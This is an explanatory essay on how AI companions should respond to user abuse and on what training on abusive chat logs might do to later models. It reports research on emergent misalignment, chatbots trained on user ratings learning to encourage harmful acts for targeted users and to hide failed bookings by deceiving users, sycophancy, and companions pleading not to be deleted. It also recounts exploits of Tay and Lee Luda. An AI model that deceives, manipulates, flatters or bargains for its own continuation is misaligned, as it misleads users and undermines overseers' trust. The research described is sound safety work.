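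Consequentialists and virtue ethicists disagree about a user who is cruel but harms nobody. If a good trial found that q was close to zero, and the companion could feel nothing, a consequentialist would have no objection to a man degrading his companion every night, and would count his relief in favour of it. A virtue ethicist would condemn him just as much as before. Danaher takes a middle position. He thinks bad character can justify regulation even when nobody gets hurt, but that a large enough proven benefit would override this justification.

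Some authors use both kinds of argument. In *Robots, Rape and Representation* (2017), Sparrow objects to robots designed to refuse sex so that users can act out rape. He argues that they may increase the number of real rapes, and that using them expresses disrespect for women and reveals a serious defect of character. Evidence that real rapes did not increase would defeat only the first objection, but it would make a ban harder to justify to legislators who think the law should prevent only harm to others.

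The two approaches also focus on different users. The 250,000 conversations in the study described earlier included about 90 blunt ones for every rude one. Even if a rude conversation did 50 times as much harm to other people as a blunt one, the blunt ones would do more harm in total. A consequentialist might therefore care more about making ordinary assistants encourage courtesy than about stopping a few cruel users, even though bluntness is at most a minor vice.

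## How a companion should respond to abuse

A company can respond to abuse of its companion in seven main ways. From mildest to most forceful, the companion can play along, deflect, name the behaviour, become less engaged, pause the conversation or end it, and the company can suspend the user's account. More forceful responses are harder for abusive users to ignore, but they do more harm when the company has misjudged the user.

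### From "I'd blush if I could" to "no"

According to Lima and Morisseau, journalists found in 2017 that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant tended to answer insults and sexual demands coyly or submissively. Siri replied "I'd blush if I could" when a user called it a bitch, and it told users to stop only after they had repeated a sexual remark eight times. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used Siri's reply as the title of a critical report in 2019. Most assistants had female voices by default, and UNESCO argued that their meek replies therefore suggested that women put up with abuse. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* reports that UNESCO wanted assistants to answer with "no" or "that is not appropriate".

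Companies had already begun to change the replies. By April 2019 Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", which isn't flirtatious but doesn't object either. Later add-ons went further. In 2022 Unilever's beauty brand Lux released one that had Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults. In 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that had Alexa explain why a remark was sexist and describe the harm verbal abuse does to women.

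Playing along is most justified in fiction, where a companion that interrupts a torture scene to object to the torturer's behavior is a poor writing partner. Outside fiction, playing along gives a cruel user the reaction he wants, and in Chu and colleagues' screenshots, chatbots played along with nearly half of harassing messages.

Putting up with abuse can fail too. *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* (Dimitropoulos, 2020) describes how Steve Worswick dealt with abuse of his chatbot Mitsuku. About 30 percent of users' messages to Mitsuku contained abuse, swearing or sex talk. Worswick first had it respond patiently, but he says this encouraged more bullying because users felt "they had a weak victim to pick on."

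### Deflecting the insult or objecting to it

Early research on replies to abuse mostly measured what people thought of them. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) tested 12 systems, including the four big voice assistants, with sexual comments, insults and demands. It repeated the prompts to see whether the systems grew more defensive, but their replies rarely varied, averaging 1.3 different replies per prompt. When Cercas Curry and Rieser had people rate such replies, the raters found polite refusal the most appropriate.

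Chin and colleagues asked participants to abuse three chatbots and report their anger, guilt and shame after each conversation. One chatbot avoided the subject, one showed empathy and one counterattacked. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic chatbot, and thought it the most capable. They rated the avoidant one worst. But the participants were abusive because the researchers had asked them to be, and people who feel guilty may not stop.

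Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, tested replies on people who were abusive of their own accord. From May to August 2020, they ran a chatbot that Alexa users could reach by saying "let's chat". When a user said something offensive, the chatbot chose one type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then counted the conversations in which the user offended again.

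| Type of reply | Example | Conversations | Offended again |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Avoid, then change the subject | The first reply, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Object, then change the subject | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the question | 1,859 | 47.1% |
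| Sympathise, then change the subject | "If I could talk about it I would", then the question | 1,814 | 43.2% |
| Avoid, use the person's name, then change the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter", then the question | 860 | 40.6% |

Changing the subject halved the rate of further offences. Without a new topic, most users offended again in their next message. This may partly be because "I'd rather not talk about that" gives a person nothing to answer, while a question about their favourite musician is easy to answer. The effect was more than a brief delay, since users who didn't offend again after the change of subject kept talking for about 13 more turns and had plenty of chances to be rude.

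The other differences are less certain. Sympathising did about 3.5 percentage points better than plain avoidance, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about 7, and Li and colleagues say they need more data to be sure. (The margins of error in the paper are only about half as wide.) The chatbot could use names only for users who had given them, and those users may be easier to calm down. Asking users why they had made an offensive remark did slightly worse than avoidance, possibly in part because the program counted offensive phrases and a user who explains an insult may well repeat it.

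The comparison between avoiding and objecting is the most useful one for a company. The two replies led to almost the same rate of further offences, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of roughly −3 to +4 points. If objecting stops abuse about as well as avoiding does, a company can choose between them on other grounds, such as what users learn from each reply. Most of the offensive remarks were sexual and Alexa has a female voice by default, so Li and colleagues worry that a chatbot that changes the subject without comment teaches users that nobody minds such remarks.

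These users also had no history with the chatbot, and the measure covers only the rest of one conversation. A man who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it bizarre if the companion answered his insults by asking about music. It is also unknown whether he would insult it less the next night.

### How to object without scolding or pleading

Gu and colleagues propose that an AI should answer demeaning messages with "calm, non-escalatory assertiveness" rather than silent compliance. It should also stay neutral and non-servile when users give blunt orders, say openly when a request is uncivil, and be respectful without flattery. It should make clear that it is a machine, so that users keep their habits with machines and people separate. These proposals are meant to protect users' manners toward each other, and Gu and colleagues don't claim that an AI deserves politeness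 for its own sake.

Lima and Morisseau fear that an assistant's objections to abuse will backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to defy someone who seems to be restricting one's freedom. A user who feels lectured may insult the assistant more. They also dislike campaigns that liken insulting Alexa to harassing a woman, since the comparison can belittle what women go through.

Lima and Morisseau's evidence for reactance is a study of 1,486 Chinese students who found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising. That is very different from a companion saying that it won't join in with an insult. The experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to that situation, and its mild objections didn't provoke more abuse. But each objection was short and led straight to another topic. A paragraph of statistics about harassment, as in the Italian campaign, could easily provoke the reactance that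 Lima and Morisseau fear.

They suggest neutral replies such as "This could be misinterpreted." That might suit an ambiguous joke, but it is an evasive answer to a clear insult like "you're worthless, nobody else would have you". A companion could say, "I'm not going to go along with that. Did something happen today?" This objects to the insult without accusing the user of sexism or claiming that the companion is hurt.

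A companion that claims to be hurt may well make some users feel guilty enough to stop. But like pleading, the claim may strengthen carry-over in those who continue, and it rewards cruel users. It also deceives everyone else, unless the company has good reason to believe it is true.

Worswick eventually took the opposite approach and made Mitsuku rude. When told it was ugly, it might reply, "Your face would make an onion cry." He reports that abusers became friendlier and that people shared the replies on internet forums. This is a developer's account of one chatbot, with no comparison group, and the new replies may have attracted people who enjoyed trading insults. Mitsuku was also an entertainment chatbot. A companion that made the same joke could hurt a user who insults it because he hates himself, and it would be demonstrating the behaviour the company wants to discourage.

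### Becoming distant, or taking a break

Knox and colleagues want companions to set limits through graduated consequences. They suggest temporary timeouts after abusive exchanges and a noticeable drop in the companion's engagement until the user makes a healthy attempt to repair the relationship.

A companion that responds to abuse by becoming less engaged has some advantages over one that responds more strongly. The user keeps access to it, and its shorter, flatter replies make abuse less entertaining. But a partner who turns cold until you apologise may not be a healthy model. Knox and colleagues criticise companions that act like insecure partners, and a user who is anxious about losing his companion might experience its coldness as more of that behaviour.

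Waiting for an apology could also reward users who alternate between abuse and remorse. The Replika user who insulted his chatbot one day and apologised the next would get renewed warmth after each apology, as in the cycle of abuse and reconciliation in violent relationships. It would be safer for the companion to return to normal when the insults stop, without requiring remorse or rewarding it. It should also say briefly why its replies have changed, or the user may think the app is broken and get angrier.

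A pause gives anger time to fade, and the company could offer a breathing exercise during it. But calming activities were less effective on provoked people in Kjærvik and Bushman's review, and the pause itself may provoke the user.

The serious risk of pausing a companion is that the user takes his anger out on someone else. If a man is shouting at his companion and it stops responding for an hour, the next person he speaks to may be his wife. If abusing a companion ever does replace abusing a person, that effect would matter most during an abrupt pause. There is no evidence on how often users redirect their anger this way, or on whether a ten-minute pause works better than a day-long one.

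Knox and colleagues propose consequences for abuse, and Gu and colleagues propose ways for the companion to reply to it. Nobody has shown that either approach changes how users treat people. Gu and colleagues say experiments are needed to establish whether theirs would reduce the carry-over of bad habits, increase it or have unintended effects.

### Letting the model end the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer chat apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature as mainly part of Anthropic's research on AI welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wants to take precautions that take few resources in case they do. It says the feature is also relevant to alignment and safeguards.

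Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's preferences through its self-reports and behavior, and reported a consistent aversion to harm. The model strongly preferred not to help with harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. Most of this occurred when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after the model had refused and tried to redirect them.

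Those tests support letting a model leave a conversation over harmful requests more strongly than over insults. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism or other large-scale violence. A user who calls a chatbot worthless isn't requesting either. In a later welfare assessment by Anthropic, a model said it would usually rather try to help abusive users than leave. That answer may only echo human writing, but so may the signs of distress that justified the feature.

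Anthropic lets its model end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. It tells the model not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Afterward, the user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

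Because the user can start a new conversation immediately, ending one by mistake does little harm, but a determined abuser can resume within seconds. Ending the conversation might give the model a way out, at least until the next one begins, but it is less effective at stopping the user than an hour's pause. Some users may even make it their goal to get the model to leave. If a companion greets its user fondly the next morning, with no memory of having left, the user also learns that the abuse had no consequences.

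Claude's ability to end abusive conversations seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to get it to end the conversation. Anthropic predicted that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. But Goa wrote in October 2026 that the company had never published figures on how often Claude uses it, so outsiders can't tell whether the prediction was right or how many of the people Claude cut off were abusive.

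Anthropic's later ban on sustained cruelty also relies mainly on ending chats. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. The rule covers all of Anthropic's products and services, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes chat-ending only on Claude.ai, the general chat service, and Claude Code, a programming tool. A companion app that another company builds on Claude may need its own way to handle abuse.

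### Suspending the account

Before he made Mitsuku rude, Worswick tried bans. Users who insulted the chatbot got five warnings, each with a siren, and then lost access for a few days. He told Dimitropoulos that this worked, though abuse was bound to fall somewhat once the worst users couldn't log in. The bans also reduced visits to his site and its advertising revenue.

Suspension is the only response that keeps an abuser from continuing the conversation, but he can go to a competitor. It also does the most harm when the company misjudges a user. The detector in the earlier worked example was right about barely a third of the conversations it flagged, so a company that used it to suspend users automatically would mostly suspend innocent ones.

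Losing a companion can seriously hurt a user. When Character.AI banned teenagers over safety concerns, it abruptly cut off vulnerable users, many of whom relied on it for social support, according to The Spark, a newsletter. Suspending users for abuse would cut them off in the same way, so a company should have a person read the whole conversation before suspending anyone, and offer a quick appeal. Because that review intrudes on users' privacy, companies should reserve suspension for repeated cruelty that milder responses have failed to stop.

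### Why companion companies put up with abuse

Companion companies' public advice is mostly about how the chatbot behaves. Replika tells users on its website that they can "teach" the chatbot to behave properly by voting down bad replies and choosing a relationship style such as "friend" or "mentor", according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. The researchers whose study the article covers reject this claim, because users said the chatbot kept harassing them after they asked it to stop.

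The same controls could weaken any limits on abuse. A user who dislikes an objection can vote it down, and if the company trains on his votes, the companion may become more submissive. Votes on replies to abuse should therefore not count the same way as votes on jokes or recipes.

Companies that have rules for users may use them mainly to shift blame. In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, researchers argue that platform policies often treat abusive output as misuse by the user rather than a failure of design. A rule also does little if the company doesn't look for most violations, as was the case with one company that McGlynn and colleagues heard from.

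Tolerating abuse is good for business because a companion company earns money from people who keep coming back. Knox and colleagues cite research in which popular companions commonly responded to goodbyes with guilt-tripping or other manipulation. A company whose product pressures users to stay is unlikely to want it to send them away. Academic researchers face this pressure too. Li and colleagues couldn't test responding to abuse with jokes or with warnings that conversations weren't private, because the rules of Amazon's competition required them to keep customers satisfied.

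But the conflict is mainly with pauses, endings and suspensions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who didn't offend again talked for another 12.3 turns on average after an objection and 13.5 after a deflection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that refuses to let its companion object to abuse can't plausibly claim that objections would lose it many customers.

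### Users in distress and users writing fiction

Someone in despair may be vicious to a companion. "You're useless like everyone else, and I'm done" contains an insult and possibly a warning of suicide, so a system that checks first for abuse could cut off a suicidal user. The companion should check for danger before it applies any rule about insults. Anthropic's exception does this for imminent risk, but it leaves out a lonely user who is in no immediate danger and has nobody else to talk to. With that user, objecting to the insult and then asking what is wrong is safer than a pause.

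A cruel user might learn to mention suicide whenever the companion is about to leave. The company should accept that some abusive conversations will last longer as a result, because a user who means it could die if the companion doesn't believe them.

When abuse might be part of a story, the companion can step out of the scene and ask, "Are we still in the story?" This is easier to answer than "Why did you say that?", which in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly led to another insult. A novelist can answer in a few seconds, and a woman who is repeating her ex-husband's words can explain what she is doing. An abusive user can lie, and the companion will sometimes believe him. If he says he is still in the story but drops the characters and plot and addresses the companion itself, it can object.

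## What abusive logs do to a model trained on them

If a company trains its next companion on conversations in which users abused the current one, the effect depends on whether the company trains on whole transcripts, only the companion's replies, or users' ratings. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of training on abuse aimed at an AI, so most of the evidence comes from training on other kinds of bad data.

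### One exchange at three stages of training

Suppose a user tells his companion, "You're useless. Say sorry or I'll delete you." The companion answers, "I'm so sorry. Please don't delete me. I'll do better." The user gives this reply a thumbs-up.

In pretraining, a model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

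where the sum covers every token in the exchange. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to whatever comes next, so it gets slightly better at predicting the insult and also at predicting that a threatened companion pleads. This doesn't make it abusive. A pretrained model can continue a transcript in either speaker's voice, and later training teaches it to keep to the assistant's. But it has seen one more example of an AI that begs.

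In fine-tuning with loss masking, the developer multiplies each term by 0 if the token is the user's and by 1 if it is the companion's:

loss = −Σ mask × log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The insult still matters because it is among the earlier tokens from which the model learns to predict the reply. The new companion learns to plead when threatened if the old one did, or to say "You're right, I'm worthless" if that was the old one's answer. In Chu and colleagues' screenshots, chatbots often played along with harassment, so unsorted logs could contain many such replies. The replies are probably a bigger problem than the insults, since the new companion will be writing the replies.

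Preference training works from comparisons. Suppose the app had also offered a calm reply, such as "I'm not going to go along with that. Did something happen today?", and that 80 percent of users who make such threats prefer the pleading one. In the standard mathematics of preference training, a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, and the ideal result is

new odds of pleading = old odds × (0.80 ÷ 0.20)^(1/β)

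where β is the strength of the penalty. If the old model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.5, the new odds are 4², or 16 to 1. Users preferred pleading by four to one, but the model now pleads about 94 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented. A smaller β would exaggerate the preference further, though real training usually stops short of the ideal.)

Abuse is rare, but that does little to protect the model at this stage. If 3 percent of users threaten their companions, those users cast a small share of all votes but nearly all the votes on replies to threats. Polite users never see those replies, so their votes help only if the model generalises from votes on other replies, perhaps by learning that most people dislike grovelling.

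### Tay and Lee Luda

The two chatbots that people usually cite when they warn about training on abuse are not clear examples of it. User messages played a different part in each case.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft had built it from public data and material written by staff, including comedians, and had advertised that it would get smarter as people talked to it. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

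Some of Tay's worst posts required no learning, because users could type "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. Tay seems to have generated other offensive posts itself, but Microsoft never published enough detail to show how many came from learning from users. Tay is good evidence that a chatbot that reuses strangers' words in public will attract people who exploit it, but weaker evidence about what happens when a company collects logs, sorts them and trains a new model on them months later.

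Lee Luda was closer to a modern companion. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and hundreds of thousands of people talked to it within weeks. Some used an online forum to swap tips for getting it to talk about sex despite its filters. Luda also made hostile remarks about lesbians, disabled people and others, and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

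Luda's prejudices probably came largely from things people had said to each other in private, rather than from the users who abused it. Scatter Lab had trained it before they used it, on private messages that people had submitted to the company's other apps, including one that analysed couples' conversations. Luda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without proper consent.

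Scatter Lab's chief executive said at the time that Luda did not learn immediately from its users, and that the company was preparing to use their inappropriate messages to teach it better responses, but Luda was suspended first. The case shows that a model can pick up prejudice and personal details from private conversations, but the abuse aimed at Luda itself was apparently never used for training.

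### What a model learns from bad replies

The best-known experiment on training with bad replies used insecure code, not abusive logs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this in about 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The paper calls this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

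In one of their control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same code no longer had this effect. What the user says can therefore change what a model learns from a reply, even if the model never learns to write the user's part. By analogy, a cruel line that a companion writes for a story the user requested may do less damage than the same line in ordinary conversation.

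Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of right answers did not. The effect also occurs in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

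The amount of bad data matters. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the set to have this effect. Abusive conversations are a much smaller share of most logs. These percentages aren't safe limits, though. Other research has corrupted models with far smaller amounts of data, and a company that fine-tunes on selected conversations, such as the longest or most emotional, may raise the share of abuse without noticing.

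Wang and colleagues also used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers suggest that models learn many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty, and that training on bad answers strengthens a nasty character because that character makes those answers more likely.

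If they are right, a log in which a companion joins in with cruelty might strengthen such a character. Pleading isn't malicious, so a log in which the companion only pleads seems less likely to do so. It might strengthen a submissive character instead, but nobody has looked for one in this way.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal activity. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of ordinary advice, or the other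 way round, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

The −0.73 slightly overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the result from the model's best-performing layer. But the finding still suggests that any bad habits a companion learns from abusive logs should show up most in conversations that resemble those logs, such as quarrels and tearful confessions. A company that tests the new model only on trivia and recipes could miss them.

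Wang and colleagues got more reassuring results with human-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real flawed code, wrong solutions to maths problems, and questions and answers with other faults, such as missing context or content that broke OpenAI's rules. Among the models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset. This suggests that ordinary human error is much less harmful than answers that a model wrote to be deliberately bad. Companion logs fall between the two, because people wrote the users' messages but a model wrote the replies that the next model would imitate.

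The damage was also easy to undo. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to almost zero in the model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. A company could probably fix such a problem with little additional training once it had detected it.

### Finding harmful examples in real conversations

Experiments on real chat data come closer to a company's situation. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed a way to predict which examples will push a model toward a trait such as malice or sycophancy. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. The score of a training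 example is then

score = v · (a − a′)

where v is the persona vector, a is the model's internal activity on the reply in the training data, and a′ is its activity on the reply it would have given itself. A high score means that the training reply shows more of the trait than the model already does.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to real collections, including the Chatbot Arena conversations in which Zeng and colleagues later searched for abuse. Models fine-tuned on examples that scored high for a trait showed more of that trait than models fine-tuned on random examples. The method also caught examples that a language model judge had missed. Some requests for romantic or sexual role-play, for instance, scored high for sycophancy. Companion companies' logs are full of romance, so training on them may make a model more sycophantic even when users aren't abusive.

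The formula also suggests that a company's newest logs carry less risk than its old ones. If the current model would have written the same reply, a − a′ is close to zero and training on the example changes the model little. The risk is greater when a company trains a firm new model on replies from an older, more submissive one. But repeatedly training a model on its own pleading could still make it plead more often.

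Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested several such methods. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small base model, on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Between 2 and 3 percent of the conversations are toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and raised its score on a test of conversational skill from 38 to 67. When they trained it on only the 5 percent of examples that looked safest, it did as well on the skill test as it had with the full set, and scored 0.8 for malice.

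An increase of less than two points is small, and it may not come from the toxic examples, because any training that teaches a base model to follow instructions could also make it more willing to follow harmful ones. But a few examples can have a large effect that an average doesn't show. In another experiment by the same researchers, a model trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code scored only about 1 for malice, and training on just the most influential examples raised the score at least tenfold.

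### Training on what users reward

Abusive users' ratings could teach a companion to give in to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

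Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible answers. A companion could similarly learn to plead only with people who enjoy it. Tests on typical users would miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2 percent of such users.

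Safety measures during training helped only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to improve the therapist chatbot, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in a flight-booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that it had booked a ticket and instead talked people out of the trip so that they wouldn't discover the booking had failed.

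The researchers simulated all these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how many real users would give them. It dates from 2024 and used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Real conversations give some support to the worry about ratings. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for praise and complaints in users' messages to chatbots from the Chatbot Arena conversations and WildChat. In both, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages. They read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for complying with an improper request. A developer that rewards every praised reply would also reward some of this compliance.

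Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models toward replies that drew praise and away from replies that drew complaints. Training on the Chatbot Arena data left one model's score on a short test unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on a harder test from 26.0 to 21.3. Training on WildChat raised another model's score on the harder test from −19.0 to 11.7. Labeling errors may partly explain the poor results, because the program that sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither was right only 55 percent of the time in complete conversations. The tests measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether the models became more submissive.

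Deleting the abusive users' ratings might not remove a model's habit of giving in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to find the preference examples that made a model agree too readily. Removing 30,000 examples found by the same method had eliminated 63 percent of a different fault, but removing 60,000 made no difference to sycophancy, probably because many harmless examples each contribute a little. If pleading is learned the same way, a companion could acquire it from thousands of pleasant conversations in which users liked the warmer reply.

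A submissive model might also attract more abuse. Zeng and colleagues found flagged hostility in 3.16 percent of messages that followed an apology from the chatbot and in 1.66 percent of the others. Part of this gap arises because hard conversations produce both apologies and insults. After they adjusted for this and for whether the user was already hostile, the odds of hostility in the next message were still about 25 percent higher following an apology. If apologies do provoke hostility, a model trained on abusive logs could apologise more, receive more abuse, and add more apologies to the next round of training data. But the study was observational, so it can't establish that apologies cause hostility, and models that apologised more received less hostility than those that apologised less.

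### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to leave some toxic text in pretraining data, although removing it all is the obvious precaution. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the data. They then tried several ways to make each version less toxic and scored its output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

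| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen prompts: clean data | Toxigen prompts: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
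| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan version was more toxic than the clean version without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The gap was largest with steering on the Toxigen prompts and with preference training on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The researchers think a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts. In their view, more examples make that representation more distinct, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing the others.

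With steering, the benefit peaked at around 10 percent. Strong steering damaged the 4chan version's general ability to predict text more than the clean version's. The weak-steering row is a fairer comparison because the two versions predicted text almost equally well there. Fine-tuning on good examples, probably the simplest treatment for a company to use, showed only a small gain.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing the most toxic 9 percent of a large text collection reduced measured toxic output by about 18 percent on average, and the ability to recognise toxicity by about 1 percent. Such filtering is worthwhile for a model that will get no further treatment. But a companion model will get plenty, and Li, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some exposure to abuse may be useful in that case.

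Neither study supports fine-tuning a companion on the submissive replies in its logs. People on 4chan mostly insult each other and groups they dislike. Training on these posts may teach a model what an insult is, but not how an AI should answer one. Many companion companies also build on models that others have pretrained, so they have no control over pretraining.

### Stories about how AIs behave

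A transcript of an abused companion also describes how an AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions influence a model. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial news stories, papers and pieces of fiction about AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The added texts showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

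The researchers then put each model in the position of an AI assistant facing a choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some questions came from articles that had also inspired the added stories, while the rest came from textbooks and had no matching stories.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with matching stories | Bad choices, other questions |
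|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good stories had a far larger effect than bad ones. The bad stories raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on questions they closely matched and had no effect on the others. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on bad stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, although bad stories added late in pretraining did cause a lasting increase. The benefit of the good stories persisted after the same training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories made bad choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

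The experiment has clear limits. It used about 2,800 stories for each matching question, the questions offered only two answers, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per model. Choosing the right answer to a question about an AI's successor is also very different from responding calmly to a user who calls the model worthless.

Still, the result suggests how pleading could spread through pretraining. If users post enough transcripts in which companions beg, a later model may learn to predict that AIs beg. At present there are probably too few such transcripts for this to matter much. The added stories came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. If each of the 30,000 screenshots in Chu and colleagues' study contained 200 tokens, they would total 6 million, roughly 800 times fewer, and a model that trains only on text can't read screenshots anyway.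 In practice, adding examples of companions responding well to abuse may do more good than deleting examples of them responding badly.

### The missing experiment

Research on abuse aimed at AI has mostly measured the abuse or the AI's replies. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) tested existing assistants with invented abusive prompts but did not train a model on the results. Zeng and colleagues discuss how to screen hostile conversations out of training data but also ran no training experiment. The ConvAbuse dataset is meant for abuse detectors, not companions.

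Some models have certainly been trained on such abuse. The Chatbot Arena conversations contain a little of it, and Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on parts of that collection. But neither group varied the amount of abuse, so their results can't show its effect. The claim that abusive logs make a later companion submissive or cruel is therefore an untested inference from experiments on insecure code, bad advice and simulated ratings.

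Researchers could fairly easily test whether the damage comes only from the companion's replies or also from the users' abuse. They could fine-tune copies of one model on four sets of conversations that differ only in whether the user is abusive or merely critical and whether the companion pleads or stays calm. They would mask the users' turns during training, then test each copy on new insults, ordinary requests and users in distress. If only the replies do damage, the two copies trained on pleading should be submissive, and the copy trained on calm replies to abuse should be fine. If the abuse also matters, that copy should behave worse than the one trained on calm replies to criticism. A second experiment could add ratings from users who prefer pleading and vary the number of those users.

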